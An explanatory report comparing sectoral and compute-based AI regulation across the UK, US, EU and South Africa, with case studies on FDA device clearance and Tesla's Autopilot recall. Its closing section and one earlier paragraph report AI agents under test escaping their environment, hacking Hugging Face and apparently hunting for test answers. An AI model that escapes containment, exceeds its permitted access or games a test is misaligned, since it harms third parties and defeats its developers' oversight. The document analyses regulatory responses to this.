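# Sectoral versus Compute-Based Regulation of AI

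## What does it mean to regulate AI by sector or by compute?

Sectoral and compute-based regulation are two ways for a government to oversee artificial intelligence (AI). In the sectoral approach, sector regulators, the public bodies that already oversee fields such as medicine, banking and road vehicles, apply their own law to the AI that people use in those fields. Compute-based regulation focuses on computing power, or compute, which is the chips and data centres that developers need to make and run AI models. A government can control that hardware directly or impose duties on any developer who uses more than a set amount of compute to make a model.

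For most of AI's history, the choice hardly arose. A program that read X-rays did nothing else, so the medical device regulator could deal with it. General-purpose models changed this because one model can do many tasks, and companies in many sectors can build it into their products. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) separates "frontier" AI from conventional tools on this basis. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Legal texts use other terms for roughly the same thing, such as "dual-use foundation model" in a 2023 US executive order and "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in European law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that these terms are not synonyms.

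### One model, three products

A rule can apply at five points in the life of a general-purpose model: the input, the model, the company, the product and the use. The example of an imaginary developer starting a new project shows where each point falls.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies three technical inputs that a developer needs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. Compute consists of thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses a great deal of electricity, and most developers rent it from a cloud company. A government can regulate compute before any model exists. For example, it might require licences to export the chips, or require cloud companies to report customers who rent very large numbers of them. Resource-based regulation is the general term for rules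 that apply to a resource an activity needs, rather than to what people do with that resource.

The developer then uses the chips to train the model. They process an enormous body of text and images and gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This arithmetic is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single multiplications. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into making a model. Suppose the developer runs 50,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the training compute is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. (People often confuse FLOP with FLOPS, operations per second, which measures a chip's speed.) The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International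 AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international review of the evidence.

Training compute does not include the compute used to run the finished model, which is called inference. Producing one answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but models produce so many answers that inference already took up most AI compute when Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024.

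Once a model has been trained, the law can regulate the model itself. It might require safety tests before release, or a published plan for dealing with dangerous abilities. Few people want these duties to apply to every student project, so legislators have often set a compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute above which the duties begin. Compute therefore has two roles in regulation. Governments can control it as hardware, and they can also use it to decide which models to regulate. Legislators who doubt that training compute is a good way to select models can apply the duties to companies instead, for instance to any developer that spends more than a set sum each year on AI research. This is called entity-based regulation.

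The developer releases the model, and three customers build on it. A software firm turns it into a hospital triage tool that ranks patients by urgency, using what they write about their symptoms. A bank builds a system that reads loan applications and recommends whether to approve them. A carmaker combines the model with cameras in a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver watches the road.

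Rules can apply to a product before it reaches the market. The software firm might have to show a medical-device regulator that the triage tool works, and the carmaker might have to pass a vehicle safety test. Rules can also apply to how a system is used. The hospital might have to leave the final ranking to a nurse, and the bank might have to give each refused applicant a reason. Because the bank does not sell its lending system, a rule about lending decisions would cover it but a rule about products on sale would not.

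### The case for judging AI where people use it

In its pure form, sectoral regulation governs AI through the existing regulator for each field where it is used. The medical-device regulator judges a triage tool, the financial regulator judges a lending system and the vehicle regulator judges a driver-assistance system, each by the standards it applies to everything else in its field. No law treats AI as a separate category or regulates the chips, the model or the developer, and nobody needs permission to train a model.

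The main reason to regulate AI by sector is that harm depends on context. Suppose the underlying model errs on the side of caution. In the triage tool, caution sends some healthy people to the front of the queue and wastes doctors' time, which may be acceptable if fewer heart attacks are missed. In the lending system, it denies credit to people who would have repaid. In the car, it causes hard braking for a shadow, and the lorry behind cannot stop. Officials cannot work out how much caution is right by testing the model alone, because the answer differs from one product to the next. The officials who know about emergency wards, default rates and rear-end collisions mostly work for sector regulators already.

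CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds the practical argument that a government can respond sooner by relying on the powers its agencies already have. In the US, one or more federal agencies already regulate virtually every sector in which companies might deploy AI. CSET considers relying on their existing powers the most effective strategy, at least in the near term. In commercial aviation, for example, it concludes that the Federal Aviation Administration generally has the powers it needs over AI in aircraft and air traffic control, but needs to update its procedures, including those for software assurance, testing, pilot licensing and cybersecurity. CSET also expects agencies across the government to be short of staff who understand AI and of agreed methods for testing whether an AI system is safe.

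Aviation is a favorable case for the argument because it has one dominant regulator and long experience with automation. The finding may carry over less well to sectors that have neither.

### The case for starting before there is a use

Under purely compute-based regulation, officials look at the hardware or at how much computation went into training a model, regardless of whether the model will end up in a hospital or a car. The developer's duties begin at that stage, before the model has any customers.

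The argument is that some models are dangerous before anyone has found a use for them. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on deployment, when people put a finished model to use, cannot contain the most serious risks by themselves, partly because officials cannot find every deployment. Training takes a huge cluster of chips, but running one copy of the finished model takes relatively little hardware. Developers sometimes publish the weights, and hackers or insiders may steal them. Criminals or hostile states can then run copies without regulators knowing.

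The other reason is that the damage may not depend on the setting in which a model is used. If a model helps someone design a pathogen, the design can spread around the world even if the conversation took place in a minor app. A model may even cause harm while only its developer's staff are using it.

An incident in the summer of 2026 supports that last point. *Cyber security*, an opinion piece by Miller for the British broadcaster LBC, recounts how AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out while OpenAI was testing them and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. It is hard to say which sector regulator should have been watching, since the incident didn't involve a triage tool, a loan or a car.

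These arguments support overseeing development, but doing so through compute needs a separate justification. Sastry and colleagues point to the hardware's physical properties. Large clusters are hard to hide, officials can count chips, suppliers can refuse to sell them to a particular buyer, and very few firms can make them. They note that the Chemical Weapons Convention works on a similar principle, since it covers the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* makes the case for using training compute as a trigger for oversight. Among models of a given type, training compute correlates strongly with ability, and it is fairly easy to measure. The largest runs also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts small developers without a special clause.

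People who agree about the danger disagree about using compute to decide which developers to regulate. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) support early oversight of frontier developers, but they regard training compute as an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do and would base the duties on features of the company instead. Sastry and colleagues themselves describe compute as only a high-level proxy for a model's abilities and concede that a narrow, specialised model can be dangerous with very little compute.

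### Who decides, and what triggers the duty

Sectoral regulation and compute thresholds specify partly different things. Sectoral regulation gives decisions to the body that knows the field, whereas a compute threshold sets what triggers a duty without specifying who will enforce it. The choice of regulator and the choice of trigger can therefore vary independently. For example, a financial regulator could require banks to report every lending system that runs on a model above a certain compute threshold. A new central AI agency could ignore compute and inspect triage tools and lending systems according to their use.

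Koonin (2026), of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, complains that calls for comprehensive regulation conflate the application of AI within a country with the development of ever more capable systems at the global frontier. He considers regulation of applications broadly feasible and already under way, but thinks traditional regulation is much less effective at the frontier. Most writers on either side accept some version of this distinction, whether or not they share his pessimism about the frontier, and few argue that sectoral or compute-based regulation is enough on its own. Sastry and colleagues expect any regime for frontier AI to include rules on deployment. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies, but leave room for rules on models and uses.

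Horizontal regulation, a single set of AI rules for every sector, combines the answers differently. The leading example is the European Union's AI Act. A horizontal law can still rely on sector regulators. In Germany, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports, the Federal Network Agency is the central authority for the Act, but the financial regulator BaFin supervises the AI that banks and insurers use in regulated financial services. The lending system in the example would therefore fall under a European rule about AI that is triggered by a use and enforced by a sector regulator. The EU has centralised enforcement for some other systems. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* explains that the EU's AI Office has exclusive authority over systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, a description that would fit a developer's chatbot.

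### Three governments at the end of 2026

The European Union has the most comprehensive legislation of the three. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and AI components for robot-assisted surgery among the "high-risk" uses, which carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and a compute threshold helps identify the models whose providers have extra ones. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and that the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. Legislators have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for creditworthiness assessments and to August 2028 for medical devices. The Act therefore already binds the developer in the example, but its high-risk duties do not yet apply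 to the bank or the maker of the triage tool.

Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI and that states are moving ahead without one. ARI, an advocacy group, counts three states that have passed safety statutes for frontier models in its policy blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. In Congress, the pending FRONTIER Act would cover only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill's final form is uncertain because one of its two sponsors is rewriting it and, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Democrats are about to take control of Congress.

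Federal officials have meanwhile relied on other tools. The Department of Commerce restricts sales of advanced chips to China. In June 2026 it used export controls to suspend access to two Anthropic models for about three weeks, which the Observer considers typical of a system that depends on executive discretion. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December under an accord with the White House.

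The United Kingdom comes closest to the sectoral design. The Financial Conduct Authority deals with AI in finance, for instance, and the Information Commissioner's Office with AI that handles personal data. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* quotes a minister, Baroness Lloyd, who told Parliament in November 2025 that "we regulate on a context-specific approach". There is no legislative framework for frontier models. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests them with the developers' voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stresses that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release.

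The committee wants Parliament to fill the gap with statutory powers, but the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, disagrees. In Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he argues that a legal duty to submit models for independent testing might make the UK lose access to American and Chinese models. His objection applies to foreign developers, who can withhold their models, but it is much weaker against rules for British hospitals and banks, because a sector regulator can enforce those rules wherever the model comes from.

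## How do sector regulators oversee AI now?

Britain's sectoral approach rests on a March 2023 government white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which has no legal force. It sets out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. AI systems should be safe, secure and robust. Organisations should be open about when they use AI and able to explain its decisions to a suitable degree. They should use it fairly, somebody should be accountable for it, and people should be able to contest a harmful decision. Ministers kept the principles out of statute because they thought a law might hold back innovation. They expected to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles later, but no such duty has followed.

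The principles therefore work only through rules that a regulator can already enforce. The Financial Conduct Authority would judge the imaginary bank's lending system under its Consumer Duty, which obliges firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and a named senior manager would answer for the part of the bank that runs it. Data protection law covers contestability, since an applicant whom the system refused without human involvement can ask for a person to review the decision. In telecoms, the regulator Ofcom treats AI as another security risk for network operators to manage, according to the Observer. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, treats software that diagnoses patients or guides their treatment as a medical device, so the maker of the triage tool would face the same kind of requirements as the maker of a heart monitor.

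The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is only loosely a sector regulator. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), the transcript of a February hearing, William Malcolm of the ICO calls it a whole-economy regulator. Its remit covers personal data anywhere in the AI supply chain, from training a model to an app on someone's phone. Britain therefore has a horizontal layer of regulation even without an AI law. Ofcom's powers are narrower. Andrew Breeze, an Ofcom director, told the same hearing that they apply to the deployment and use of AI, and only in the sectors that Parliament has assigned to Ofcom. At the time, Ofcom was investigating the social network X over its chatbot Grok, partly on the ground that X may not have taken proper account of people's privacy.

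Existing rules do not always fit AI. People can ask an organisation to delete data about them, for example, but a developer cannot simply remove one person's data from a trained model. Malcolm told the committee that regulators have to decide which filters or blocks would satisfy the right to deletion instead.

These bodies also mostly act after a product is on sale. When a committee member asked whether the regulators could refuse approval to a new AI product, Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), said hers could not. Malcolm said that organisations must consult the ICO about high-risk uses of data but that it cannot veto them. Medical devices are an exception, because makers must show that a device meets safety requirements before selling it.

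### The Growth Lab and the missing bill

A firm with a new AI product may have several regulators and be unsure what each expects. The government set up the AI Growth Lab for such firms, and in June 2026 it chose legal services as the first field. The lab is meant to give clear, practical information on how existing rules apply to new uses of AI (ICO, 2026). A company that wants to automate conveyancing, the legal work of transferring ownership of a house, can get support from the Legal Services Board, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers and the ICO in one place. Applications opened in August, according to the government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab* page (2026), and Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports plans to extend the lab to other sectors.

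The lab that has opened offers no exemptions from the rules, although the Observer describes it as a place where companies test products under temporary exemptions. According to the government's launch notice, *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026), taking part does not amount to approval and all legal requirements stay the same. Exemptions would need new legislation, and ministers plan to use the Regulating for Growth Bill. The official guidance *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) explains that the bill would let the government suspend or modify laws for approved businesses while they test a product on the live market, and make the change permanent if the test went well. Giving ministers this power would be a considerable shift, because sector regulators currently apply the law that Parliament gave them.

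In July 2024, the incoming Labour government promised a separate AI bill covering the developers of the most powerful models. It was never going to affect sector regulators much. In evidence published by UK Parliament, an expert witness told a parliamentary committee in autumn 2025 that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected it to do little about systems already in use. Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) notes that the bill was missing from the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's legislative programme. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress on the bill in September under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham.

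Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended not legislating by claiming that Britain has in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass or escape human control. He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thinks Narayan overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, which is different from a prohibition. Narayan's argument also applies only to models trained in Britain, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the advanced ones.

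Ministers have been more willing to act through a cybersecurity law. On 19 October 2026 they tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related incidents happen and to prevent repeats. Smith's critical comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), reads it much more broadly, arguing that an AI developer anywhere in the world could come within the bill as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data centre used its model. According to Smith, the government could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions. The bill was still before the House of Lords later in the autumn, according to Jones's *Cyber resilience reporting*.

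Burnham supports an international agreement. On 30 November he told MPs that he wanted countries to adopt four safeguards at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, including human control of AI systems and independent assessment of how companies manage risk, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. Two parliamentary committees have asked for a statute and a new regulator, but the 2023 domestic system remains in place for now.

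### South Africa chooses its existing regulators

South Africa's government published a draft National AI Policy on 10 April 2026. Under the draft, authorities for mining, energy, finance, health and other sectors would each govern AI in their own field, and there would be no single AI regulator.

*The CIO's case for South Africa's AI governance model* (Maetsa, 2026) explains why South Africa chose to rely on existing regulators rather than create a new one for AI. Officials had studied the EU's AI Act and policies in countries such as Chile, Norway and Rwanda. One of them told Parliament that the department shared concerns about the European model and wanted a middle course. A new regulator would have had no enforcement record and little expertise in any one industry, and would have needed a lot of money and staff, while South Africa already had experienced regulators in its major sectors.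 Maetsa gives the example of an AI system that monitors seismic activity in a mine. If it fails silently, people underground may die, and the mine safety inspectorate understands that risk in a way a general AI office would not.

Maetsa works for Sasol, an energy and chemicals company that would deal with these regulators. He admits that they could set conflicting standards unless somebody coordinates them. His example, a system that optimises combustion in an energy plant, would fall under the energy regulator, the environment department and workplace safety law.

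South Africa's draft AI policy did not create a single regulator, but it proposed seven new institutions, including a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board and an AI Insurance Superfund, according to TechCentral's *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*. Khusela Diko, who chairs the parliamentary committee concerned, would rather strengthen existing bodies and define their mandates precisely.

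The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, after 16 days, when journalists discovered that some of its references were fictitious. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes him as calling the failure more than "a mere technical issue". TechCentral reports that at least six of the 67 references were fictitious, most plausibly the output of an AI tool that nobody had checked. Officials now intend to issue national guidelines and let each sector write its own AI strategy, which is if anything more sectoral than the first draft. iAfrica's *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* reports that the new version will not reach the cabinet before March 2027, with public consultation to follow. South Africa has therefore stated its reasons for sectoral regulation clearly, but there is no evidence yet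 of how well the policy works.

### Finding the powers an agency already has

Both governments assume that their regulators have the powers they need. CSET proposes checking this one sector at a time, by comparing the ways people might use AI there with the legal authority agencies already hold. Existing powers will cover some uses. Where an agency lacks the power, or has it but lacks a workable procedure, the comparison shows lawmakers what to add. CSET designed the method for legislators and outside researchers as well as the agencies themselves, and believes it would work in most sectors.

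CSET tried this approach on commercial aviation, looking separately at AI on board aircraft and AI in air traffic control. It chose aviation partly because the risks of automation there had already been studied extensively. It found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has enough authority but needs to update its procedures.

Aviation engineers traditionally trace each part of a program back to a written requirement and test that the code meets it. In a neural network, the behaviour comes from numerical weights that no engineer wrote, so there is no line of code to trace. The agency can lawfully certify or reject such a system even if it has no good method for deciding which to do. Pilot licensing raises a similar problem, because a test of flying skill may be a poor measure of how well a pilot supervises a system that flies by itself. A legal survey can establish that an agency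 may act, but not whether it can act competently. The experience of two other American regulators, which have dealt with AI products for years, is better evidence on that question.

### Clearing an AI medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices before they reach patients. If the software firm wants to sell its triage tool to American hospitals, it must first work out whether the tool counts as a medical device, which depends largely on the tool's intended use. A 2016 law excludes some software that advises clinicians, provided that the clinicians can review the basis of each recommendation themselves. A tool that scores emergency patients without explanation would probably still count as a device.

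The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices fall in the middle class and go through a route called 510(k). The maker has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market, known as the predicate. To do this, the maker compares the two devices' intended use and technology and submits test results. For an X-ray reader, those results might come from images that specialists have already labelled. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device. A new kind of device with no predicate can use the De Novo route if its risk is low or moderate, and later products can then cite it as their predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

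The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries on 4 September 2026, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the previous year's count as 1,451. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, which analysed the list when it had 1,247 entries, counted only ten devices in the first ten years after 1995 and 253 in 2024 alone. Of the 1,247 devices, 96% had come through the FDA's 510(k) pathway.

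That percentage explains how one agency can process so many products. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes the FDA as saying that its review covers a device's overall safety and effectiveness, including whether the studies had a suitably diverse group of patients. But a maker can get clearance by showing equivalence to an older product, without showing that patients whose doctors use the new one live longer or recover faster.

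AI software can change a lot after it goes on sale, and a maker ordinarily needs a new FDA clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker whose model improves with every new batch of data could therefore have to apply constantly. In December 2022 Congress gave makers another option, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes in its original application which changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. A plan for software that reads X-rays might allow retraining on images from new brands of scanner, as long as accuracy on a fixed test set stays above a stated level. A change outside the plan, such as reading scans of children for the first time, would still need a new review.

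This works well when the maker controls the model, but the firm behind the triage tool built it on a general-purpose model, whose developer may update or retire that model for reasons unrelated to hospitals. The firm could hardly describe such changes in advance. It would have to secure a fixed version of the model by contract, or run a copy of an open model on its own machines.

The FDA has little experience with generative AI. The Medical Futurist reports that, as of September 2026, the agency had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a large language model, the type of model behind chatbots. This finding may depend on what manufacturers disclose, because in 2025 the FDA used its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* to ask them to identify such devices in their public summaries. Even so, the FDA's long record comes overwhelmingly from narrow programs, many of which do a single task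 on a single type of image. That record is good evidence that a sector regulator can handle narrow AI, but much weaker evidence that it can handle the general-purpose models that made the choice of regulatory design pressing.

### Recalling two million cars

In the United States, carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve driver-assistance systems before drivers use them. Once a system is in use, the agency can demand documents and data from the manufacturer and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was active shortly before the impact.

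NHTSA used these powers to investigate Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. It opened the case in August 2021, after several Teslas had driven into emergency vehicles stopped at the roadside, and widened it in June 2022. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, although it did not accept the agency's analysis. The remedy was a software update that added warnings and checks to keep drivers attentive.

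NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It found that drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. The same month, it opened a new inquiry into whether the update was good enough, because Teslas with the new software had continued to crash and drivers could easily reverse part of the fix.

The case strongly supports the argument from context. NHTSA mainly found problems with how drivers used Autopilot. The system did too little to hold their attention, and its name led them to expect more than it could do. No test of the underlying neural network would have revealed these problems, but an agency with decades of experience investigating crashes knew to look for them.

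However, the Autopilot case moved slowly. The recall came 28 months after the case opened, and people continued to use Autopilot throughout. A carmaker can send new software to its whole fleet overnight, so an agency that works at this pace may finish analyzing a system after the manufacturer has replaced it.

### Expertise, and the staff to use it

At the parliamentary hearing in February, Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, which do great good and great damage and have a special regulator in every developed country. Breeze replied that much depends on the analogy. If AI is more like electricity, a general technology that affects every industry, it makes sense to leave each industry's regulator to deal with its effects. Lord Harper, a former minister, favoured the sector-based approach in a June 2026 debate, supporting common principles for existing regulators and opposing a single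 AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, add that a central body could lack the specialist knowledge to judge AI in fields as different as healthcare and legal services.

The Autopilot case supports their claim about knowledge of the field. But regulators also need enough people who understand the technology, and the evidence from the hearing on this is very uneven. Ofcom has around 100 technology experts and 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, and Breeze said that it had the resources to keep up. The EHRC, which enforces equality law in every sector, had a budget of £17.1 million in 2012, the minimum it then needed for its legal functions. Stephenson said that the budget had stayed at that figure since, which she described as a 35% cut over ten years, while the commission took on more duties. She expected only a small increase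 in the coming year.

Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that several regulators told MPs their biggest obstacle is a lack of resources, not legal powers. They have an interest in saying so, since a public body will naturally prefer a larger budget to a new rival. The complaint is still plausible, because powers have been growing faster than budgets. Malcolm said that recent legislation would let the ICO demand technical reports from companies and compel witnesses for the first time. The ICO would need engineers who can understand those reports to make much use of them.

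American agencies face the same difficulty. CSET warned of gaps in their expertise and in AI testing. An executive order of October 2023 had begun to address these gaps, though CSET thought it too early to judge the results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The FAA may have full authority over AI in a cockpit, but it cannot use that authority well until someone works out how to test the AI properly and the agency hires people to run the tests.

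Expertise also varies between fields. Stephenson considers British healthcare well regulated, so the EHRC can work through the health regulators when it has a concern about discrimination. She contrasts it with social security, where the tax authority used AI to look for parents claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, she says, the family had not left permanently. Some had flown out and come home overland through Ireland, and the data showed only the flight. Someone who knew the benefit system and its records could have predicted this mistake, and the case for sectoral regulation depends on regulators making such predictions. Stephenson thinks social security might need additional regulation or support.

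## What do sector regulators miss, duplicate or contradict?

Regulatory fragmentation, the division of one problem among several authorities, can cause gaps, overlaps and conflicts. A gap exists when no authority has the power to act on a harm. An overlap exists when several authorities ask a company for the same thing. A conflict exists when a company cannot comply with one rule without breaking another. Usually only a legislature can close a gap, because regulators cannot give themselves new powers. Authorities can often reduce an overlap by sharing the information they collect, but resolving a conflict requires someone with the power to decide which rule takes precedence.

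Britain has a gap in its oversight of AI-generated falsehoods. At the February 2026 hearing of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Andrew Breeze of Ofcom first said he could not immediately think of anything outside the remits of the three regulators present. When an MP later asked about misleading content made with AI, he replied that Ofcom can act if the content is criminal, for instance because a foreign state is using it to interfere in British democracy, or if it harms children in ways the law specifies. He said he knew of no British organisation that regulates the rest.

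Parliament chose that gap when it passed the Online Safety Act, deciding to leave most legal content for adults alone. The Act covers platforms where users share content with each other, search services and pornography providers. Breeze said that some AI chatbots and image generators do not fall squarely within it. This second gap was unintended, because these tools became popular after the government had drafted the categories.

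Three American states have overlapping rules for frontier AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A developer may therefore have to report one incident to three state governments. California allows 15 days for most reports and New York allows 72 hours. A developer that files everywhere within 72 hours meets both deadlines, so the rules create extra paperwork but do not conflict.

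Overlap can also leave no regulator in charge. Lord Murray asked the three British regulators which of them was best placed to deal with bias in AI, and nobody named a lead regulator. Mary-Ann Stephenson described the EHRC's power to gather evidence of discrimination, and William Malcolm described the ICO's guidance and its new power to require technical reports.

True conflicts are harder to find. Malcolm pointed to a tension within his own field, data protection. The law requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need, but using less data sometimes creates more bias. If the imaginary bank wants to check whether its lending system refuses more applicants from one ethnic group, it needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which the law protects especially strictly. The bank can probably comply with both equality and data protection law, since the latter allows some equality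 monitoring. OpenAI faced a sharper conflict in 2025, when an American court hearing a copyright claim by the *New York Times* ordered it to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, although European law gives people a right to have such data erased.

Safety and competition may also come into conflict. A Mondaq article reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation.

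### Who had jurisdiction over the Hugging Face hack?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test environment should have kept them off the internet, but AI agents running on the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems, apparently looking for the answers to their test, and the only customer content they opened was five datasets. Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed only well after the attack had ended and the FBI had learned of it.

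The damage was modest, but no sector regulator's remit covered the incident, and one of the models was an unreleased OpenAI model. The FBI investigates computer crime, but the main federal statute targets people who intentionally enter a system without permission. It is unclear how prosecutors could apply it to a company that did not know what its agents were doing.

SB 53 looked more relevant, since California wrote it for frontier developers. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists what counts as a critical safety incident, including loss of control over a model, if it results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes a catastrophic risk as an incident that kills at least 50 people, involves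 a chemical or biological weapon, or causes losses above $1 billion. The list also includes a model that deceives its developer to subvert safety controls, which is perhaps closer to what happened. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state nevertheless said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold. The hack was not reportable because of how the law defines an incident, rather than because of its compute threshold.

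Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked the state to broaden its law by requiring that models be monitored, during both training and testing, for conduct that could breach another company's security. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable.

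The European Commission was better placed to ask questions. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August, about three weeks after the hack. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can formally request information from a provider, with fines for false or misleading answers, and evaluate the model if the information is insufficient. OpenAI had briefed the Commission before the incident became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had done the same about tests in which its Claude models hacked three companies.

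It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that is still being tested. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. A court may have to settle the question. By December the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or in January.

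No authority had a clear power to halt the tests. In August the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa, asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop all tests of the kind that led to the hack until it could run them safely. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, from the Iowa Attorney General's Office, uses the words "cease and desist", but a letter cannot compel a company to stop. Alabama then opened its own investigation under its consumer protection laws. In November a panel of experts appointed by Newsom recommended that companies report critical incidents within 48 hours and that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown when a developer refuses to contain a dangerous system, CalMatters reports. The shutdown proposal suggests that California does not already have that power.

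California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, alleging that its poorly secured tests were a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Public nuisance is an old doctrine against conduct that endangers or obstructs the community, and governments have used it against polluters and opioid manufacturers. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements to the public, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson responds that the company takes the problem seriously and that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

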